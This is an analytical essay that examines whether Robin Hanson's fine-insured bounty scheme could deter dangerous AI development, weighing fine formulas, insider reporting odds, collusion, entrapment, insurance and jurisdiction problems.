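Under Robin Hanson's scheme of fine-insured bounties, anybody who proved an offence in court would collect a bounty, whether or not the offence had harmed them or anyone else. An SEC whistleblower, by contrast, cannot take the case to court herself if the agency ignores her tip. Hanson designed the scheme for crime in general, where offenders often hide themselves and the evidence from their victims. Since 2022 others have proposed using it to stop the development of dangerous AI.

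### Insurance, fines and hunters

In his slides *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, Hanson leaves three decisions to the state: which acts are crimes, whether a particular person is guilty, and how much priority each crime deserves. He would hand most of the rest of criminal law to private parties.

Everyone would have to carry insurance against legal liability. The slides suggest a limit that would cover perhaps 99 percent of fines, and *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* puts it at a few million dollars or more. Insurers would have to show that they could pay, and they could drop a client only at a known renewal date.

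Fines would replace prison as the official punishment for every crime except being uninsured, and the insurer would pay them. Insurers and clients could then bargain over how to prevent crime. A client might accept a curfew, wear an ankle bracelet or let the insurer read his bank records in return for a lower premium. The contract could also set his punishment if convicted, and Hanson's list of possible punishments includes prison, exile, torture and death. Someone with a long criminal record might find affordable cover only by agreeing to live on an isolated work farm. Hanson argues that such a person might otherwise be in prison, and that the public could subsidise his premiums. But a client who must either accept an insurer's terms or commit the crime of being uninsured has little bargaining power, so a legislature would have to limit those terms.

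Bounty hunters would investigate and prosecute, and the first to convince a court would receive the bounty. They could also earn bounties by exposing each other's crimes, which Hanson expects would keep them from protecting one another as police officers do. He has not settled what powers hunters would have to search private property and data, although hidden offences are often impossible to prove without them.

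A hunter could act on the faulty valve before the chemical plant exploded, as a relator could in a qui tam suit. The plant's insurer would also have a reason to inspect the valve, and could pay the fine if the owner could not. In the United States, however, the constitutional objections to relators would apply more strongly to hunters, because hunters would be prosecuting crimes.

### Why the fine differs from the bounty

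In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson sets the fine, F, at the harm, h, divided by the chance of conviction, p, plus the cost of enforcement, e:

F = h / p + e.

This is the damages multiplier for wrongdoers who often escape, plus a charge for the hunters' work. Suppose an offence does $10,000 of harm, hunters convict one offender in four, and each conviction costs them $5,000. The fine is then $45,000. On average, each offence costs the insurer $11,250, which covers the harm and $1,250 of enforcement costs. The insurer therefore has a reason to prevent any offence it can prevent for less than that.

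The bounty in this example would be only about $5,000, because if hunters could earn much more than a conviction cost them, others would join until the profit disappeared. The remaining $40,000 of the fine could compensate a victim or go to the government. Hanson wants the fine to be much larger than the bounty. If hunters' costs made up most of the fine, most of the harm would come from catching offenders, and society might do better to make the act legal.

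The state can set the fine to control how much insurers and their clients spend on preventing offences, and set the bounty separately to control how much hunters spend on finding them. In *Expand Bounty Hunting*, Hanson proposes starting the bounty low and raising it slowly with the time since the crime, so that the public pays little for easy cases and more for hard ones.

Estimating p is difficult because nobody can count undetected crimes directly. In his slides, Hanson suggests making everyone keep private records for about ten years, then occasionally choosing a region at random and giving everyone in it the lowest level of privacy. If this revealed four times as many offences as usual, the normal chance of conviction would be about one in four. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future results, would supply estimates for the other regions. This method might work for a common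 crime like burglary, but not for a handful of secret AI projects.

### A bounty on AI development

Andrew Quinn applied Hanson's scheme to AI in 2022. He imagined Arkansas imposing a $1,000 fine on anyone who tried to advance AI and paying the money to whoever turned them in. In 2025 he published a longer version, which he says he drafted with the help of AI.

Extinction Bounties' *The Goal*, a page on a website that promotes such bounties, describes a similar plan on a larger scale. A company that trains an advanced model needs expensive chips and many specialists, so its suppliers and staff will probably suspect what it is doing. Insurers would audit anyone working close to the forbidden area, and hunters would watch anyone the insurers had dropped. The page compares companies that take such risks to organised criminals, who protect themselves by keeping silent, and a large bounty would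 give every colleague a reason to report them.

Extinction Bounties differs from Hanson on how to treat people who cannot pay. Its *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* proposes jail for those who still owe money after losing their savings and homes. It also leaves open whether insurance should be compulsory, since few people will ever come close to committing the offence.

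### Whether a hundred people can keep a secret

Quinn argued that the more people work on a forbidden project, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. Suppose each of n employees has the same chance, p, of reporting, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one reports is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of 100 employees has a 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance that nobody reports is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one report is about 63 percent.

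| People who know | 0.1% chance each | 1% chance each | 3% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A company can reduce this risk by telling fewer people. If each employee who knows that a project is illegal has a 3 percent chance of reporting it, telling only five employees instead of all 100 cuts the chance of at least one report from 95 to 14 percent.

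Colleagues also don't decide independently, because they share managers, friends and often beliefs about the work. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that all 100 employees are loyal and would never report, and a 50 percent chance that each would report with a probability of 2 percent. The average employee still has a 1 percent chance of reporting, but the chance that anyone reports falls from 63 to 43 percent. If instead nine companies in ten have completely loyal staff, and employees at the tenth each have a 10 percent chance of reporting, the average is again 1 percent, but the chance of a report is only 10 percent. A company that hires for loyalty could therefore be much less likely to be reported than the simple formula suggests.

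However, a bounty can also make one report more likely to lead to another. If only the first person to report gets paid, an employee who suspects a colleague is about to report has a strong reason to do it first. A rumour could then raise everyone's chance of reporting at once. The size of the bounty matters too, since an employee who expects $10 million will probably be less loyal than one who expects $1,000. Nobody knows what these probabilities would be in a real AI company, so the calculation supports the claim that large secret projects are fragile but doesn't show how fragile they are.

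### From $82 trillion to $1 million

Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* applies Hanson's rule to human extinction. It values each of 8.2 billion lives at $10 million, as Weil's near-miss calculation does. For a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, the expected harm is

8.2 billion × $10 million ÷ 1,000 = $82 trillion.

The $82 trillion figure ignores future generations and is only the first part of Hanson's formula. If the chance of conviction were 63 percent, the fine would be about $130 trillion. Even $82 trillion is about 8,200 times what today's insurance market could cover.

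The site accepts that nobody could pay such a fine, but argues that the threat of it would be enough. It says a talented young person with many other careers open to her would not choose one that might cost her $1 million every time somebody reported her. This is plausible if she has to pay the fine herself. But her employer could promise to pay it, and a company that can offer a $100 million signing bonus, as Sam Altman said Meta had, could easily afford to. Insurance against the fine, with the employer paying the premium, would also remove the risk of bankruptcy that the site relies on to deter her.

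For companies, the site proposes repeated fines. A hunter could name the dates of a violation, collect the bounty and file again if the work continued. The site suggests that the fine could reach $1 million per person per day in the extreme case. The table shows what this would cost two companies over a year, one with revenue of $500 million, the threshold at which California's frontier AI law starts to apply in full, and one with revenue of $20 billion.

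| How often the company pays $1 million | Cost in a year | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| Every day | $365 million | 73% | 1.8% |
| Every day for each of 100 staff | $36.5 billion | 7,300% | 183% |

A single fine would be too small to deter either company, and the larger one could still afford a daily fine. Only a daily fine on each employee would stop both, but a hunter might then have to prove what 100 people did each day. Even $36.5 billion in fines over a year might not deter a company with enough backing and a large enough prize. The company in Weil's example, which has a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion, would still expect a profit after paying that amount.

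At this point the fine no longer has much to do with Hanson's formula. His fine is a price, so a company that could do more than $82 trillion of good by taking the risk could pay it and go ahead. A fine meant to make the work impossible is a ban, like the $10,000 in Texas's abortion law, and can be set without estimating the chance of extinction. That removes one of the worst difficulties of near-miss damages but makes the definition of the offence far more important.

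### Too many hunters, or too few

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, made the classic economic case for paying private enforcers. A police officer on a salary gains little from enforcing a $45,000 fine, so he and the offender are both better off if he accepts a $10,000 bribe. They proposed letting a private enforcer keep the whole fine, so that no bribe below $45,000 would be worth taking. An enforcer who lost would have to pay the defendant's legal costs, a rule that might have discouraged many of the suits over expired patent numbers.

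Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, found a flaw in paying enforcers the whole fine. A government can save money on enforcement by catching few offenders and fining them heavily. For an offence that does $10,000 of harm, it might catch one offender in ten and fine him $100,000. But if hunters receive the $100,000, they will spend up to that sum on each conviction and catch many more than one in ten, which undoes the saving that the high fine was meant to achieve.

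The same thing would happen in the earlier example if the bounty rose from $5,000 to the full $45,000. If hunters then convicted 80 percent of offenders and competition raised their costs to $45,000 per conviction, enforcement would cost $36,000 per offence, more than three times the harm. Lowering the fine would help, but in Landes and Posner's model, competing hunters enforce more than an ideal public agency would, even at the best fine. Landes and Posner acknowledge that this does not justify preferring real public agencies, which may be far from ideal.

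Polinsky (1980), in *Private versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, showed that hunters may also do too little, because they earn money only from people who break the law. A public agency can keep paying its inspectors out of taxes when there is nobody left to fine.

One of Polinsky's examples shows how far short hunters can fall. With dollar figures attached, suppose that nobody can pay more than $1 million, that people's gains from the offence are spread evenly between zero and $1 million, and that detecting every offence would cost $250,000 for each potential offender. If hunters convict a share p of offenders, people who would gain less than p × $1 million obey the law, and a share 1 − p of the population breaks it. For each potential offender, hunters then collect p × (1 − p) × $1 million and spend p × $250,000. Competing hunters stop expanding when the two are equal:

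(1 − p) × $1 million = $250,000, so p = 75%.

A quarter of the population would still break the law, however much harm each offence did. A monopoly hunting company would deter even fewer people, because it would want to keep a supply of offenders, whose fines are its revenue. It would deter only 37.5 percent of the population, leaving more than 60 percent to offend. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* says that its own model strengthens this argument about an enforcer who foresees that strong deterrence will reduce its revenue.

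Polinsky found that the government can correct the shortfall among competing hunters by paying a bounty that differs from the fine. In the example, the bounty needed is $250,000 divided by the share who still offend. Raising the conviction rate to 95 percent would take a bounty of $5 million, and raising it to 99 percent would take $25 million. The fine is only $1 million, so taxpayers would have to pay the difference.

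Extinction risks resemble Polinsky's case more than Landes and Posner's, because the harm from a single offence is so large that society would want to deter everyone. Professional hunters might go out of business after spending years watching AI companies that obeyed the law. Insiders are more promising, because an engineer learns about a forbidden project by doing her job and doesn't need to make a living from bounties.

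### Paying a friend or buying silence

Hanson's separate fine and bounty can correct both errors, but any difference between them creates an opportunity for fraud. Garoupa and Klerman show in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* that a bounty below the fine encourages bribery, while a bounty above it encourages people to stage offences. A bounty equal to the fine avoids both problems in their model, but an offender can still have a friend report him. The table assumes that the offender himself pays a fine of $50 million.

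| Bounty | Result if the offender's friend reports first | Bribes that suit both offender and hunter |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | The two lose $40 million between them | $10–50 million |
| $50 million | They lose nothing | None |
| $60 million | They gain $10 million | None |

Landes and Posner illustrate the friend's role with a thief who takes $10 at a time, has a 1 percent chance of conviction each time, and faces a $1,000 fine that goes to whoever catches him. The expected fine is $10, enough to cancel his gain. If he can see a hunter coming and arrange to report himself first, he gets the fine back and has to return only the $10, so his expected cost falls to 10 cents. If the law refused to pay offenders, he could hire somebody else to turn him in.

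Quinn pointed out in 2022 that offenders who turned themselves in would be paying themselves. Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* has the same weakness, because the first person to expose a violation receives the whole fine. Hanson would pay no bounty when an offender quickly turns himself in, and would lower the fine. This doesn't stop an offender from having a secret ally report him, because the ally looks like any other hunter. If a legislature excluded everyone who took part, it would also exclude employees who worked on the project, and the argument about leaks depends on paying them.

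Setting the bounty well below the fine protects better against collusion, but insurance can remove that protection. If the insurer pays the whole $50 million fine and the client's friend collects the $10 million bounty, the two conspirators make $10 million. To prevent this, the insurer would have to make the client lose at least as much as the bounty, by having the client pay part of the fine or by imposing some other punishment.

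A low bounty makes bribery more attractive. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* describes a hunter who finds an AI company secretly training a dangerous model. She could claim $10 million of the $50 million fine, but the company offers her $15 million to keep quiet. For a crime already over, the bribe works like a smaller fine. Here the model is still in training, so the bribe also gives the company time to finish it.

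Hanson thinks such deals would be difficult because another hunter may have the same evidence, and the blackmailer may demand more money later or be recording the conversation to prove the company's guilt. He would also forbid most contact between hunters and insurers if the fine is more than about three times the bounty. A hunter then couldn't warn an insurer about a crime that a client was planning, and might instead wait for the crime and collect the bounty.

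He is less concerned about amateurs who find evidence by chance, because they spend little on looking for it. That may be reasonable for theft, but in an AI company the amateurs are the engineers, and their silence could matter more than any professional hunter's work.

English history supports Hanson's point about rival hunters. Garoupa and Klerman explain that informers often settled cases privately, though this was forbidden, because they usually received only half of the fine. The abuse was worst when the monarch gave one person the sole right to enforce a law. Complaints about one such person, Sir Stephen Proctor, led James I to imprison him in the Tower of London. Where anyone could sue, notorious offenders sometimes refused to pay an informer because they expected another to sue them anyway. By the same reasoning, a company with 100 potential informants would gain little by bribing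 one, but a company with five might be able to bribe them all.

In the early thirteenth century, accusers and defendants settled about 40 percent of the private prosecutions known as appeals. Judges later responded by sending abandoned cases to a jury anyway, so paying the accuser no longer protected the defendant. Settlements became less common, but the number of appeals fell by more than half, because victims got no reward for winning and could no longer expect a settlement payment. A legislature that stopped AI companies from paying for silence would therefore have to keep the official bounty attractive.

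### Hunters who create offences

Hanson's slides list the thief-taker, a private catcher of criminals in eighteenth-century England, among the forerunners of his hunters. According to London Lives' *Prosecutors and Litigants*, the legal system then relied mainly on victims and other private individuals to start prosecutions, and the government encouraged them with rewards.

The best-known thief-taker, Jonathan Wild, sent dozens of criminals to the courts. History Today's *Execution of the Thief-Taker General* says he had probably organised many of the thefts himself. He betrayed thieves who crossed him. Executed Today's *1725* adds that he turned in members of his own gang once they were worth less to him than the £40 government reward for a conviction, and that his evidence against them was sometimes false. In 1718 Parliament made it a capital crime to take a reward for returning stolen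 goods without trying to catch the thief. Wild was hanged in May 1725, but Parliament kept the statutory rewards until 1818.

Garoupa and Klerman describe a fraud in which the hunter and the offender cooperated. Under a law of 1744, anyone who brought a beggar before a magistrate received ten shillings, while the beggar spent only a few days in a house of correction. Many beggars agreed to be caught in return for a share of the reward. Garoupa and Klerman argue that this did not happen with serious crimes, because no reward could outweigh hanging or transportation. Their argument explains why thieves did not volunteer to be caught, but Wild did not need them to, because he could encourage a theft, keep the profit and then let somebody else hang for it.

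Keeping the bounty below the fine therefore doesn't stop a hunter from trapping someone. A hunter could persuade a junior engineer to start a forbidden training run and then report the company, or could plant evidence of one. Hanson would keep courts sceptical, make hunters pay for any harm they caused and offer bounties for catching dishonest hunters. Landes and Posner add that framing an innocent person is usually a poor investment, because true charges are easier to prove. They also note that defendants can plead entrapment and that salaried police commit the same abuses. These are reasonable replies, but a court would find it harder to recognise planted evidence in the records of a training run than to ask who had a stolen watch.

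### Who would insure the developer

Insurance generally doesn't cover deliberate wrongs. California's Insurance Code, for example, frees an insurer from liability for a loss the insured caused wilfully. Hanson's scheme would need an exception, since his insurers pay even when their clients commit crimes on purpose.

Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* replies that insurers would be protecting honest clients against accidents and false accusations, and would charge reckless ones unaffordable premiums. Insurers would then decide which AI projects can go ahead. If they kept cutting back their cover for AI risks, compulsory insurance could stop legal work as well as illegal work. A large developer could set up its own insurer to get round this, but that insurer would have little independence from the company it was supposed to monitor.

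It is hard to set a fine that insurers can pay and that is also large enough to make them monitor their clients. Insurers could easily cover $1 million, but so small a loss would hardly make monitoring worthwhile. They would monitor carefully if the fine were $82 trillion, but no insurer could pay it.

### Moving abroad, and deciding what to forbid

A company could avoid Quinn's $1,000 fine by leaving Arkansas, like the many Texans who travelled to other states for abortions. He suggested that high bounties might lead hunters to bring outsiders into a state where the hunters could collect, but this seems more likely to encourage kidnapping than to solve the problem. *The Goal* calls the international side "secretly the hardest part" and refers to treaties, coalitions and extraditions. People who ban a polluting factory at least escape its smoke if it moves abroad, but a project that could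 cause human extinction would leave them in as much danger as before, and they could no longer inspect it.

A government that adopted the scheme would also have to say what it forbids. Hanson leaves this to the state, but *The Goal* suggests keeping the exact rule "a little fuzzy". Existing models and products built on them would generally be allowed, while training a more powerful model would probably lead to a fine. An official enforcing this rule could use some judgement in borderline cases, but a hunter paid $10 million per conviction would pursue every one of them, much as the false-marking relators went after expired patents.

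Vague rules would affect careful people most. *The Catches* acknowledges that researchers might avoid any unusual work, including work on making AI safer, for fear of breaking the rules by accident. It relies on paying hunters only after a conviction to discourage baseless claims, but an honest company would still have to defend itself against any that were brought. American courts can also strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits.

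A legislature could instead require developers to have a licence to train any model using more than a fixed amount of computing power. Engineers, insurers and judges could check whether a company had exceeded that limit. But the rule would cover some large, harmless projects and exempt a dangerous model if someone found a way to train it below the limit. A hunter would earn nothing for reporting that model, even if she understood the danger better than anyone in government.
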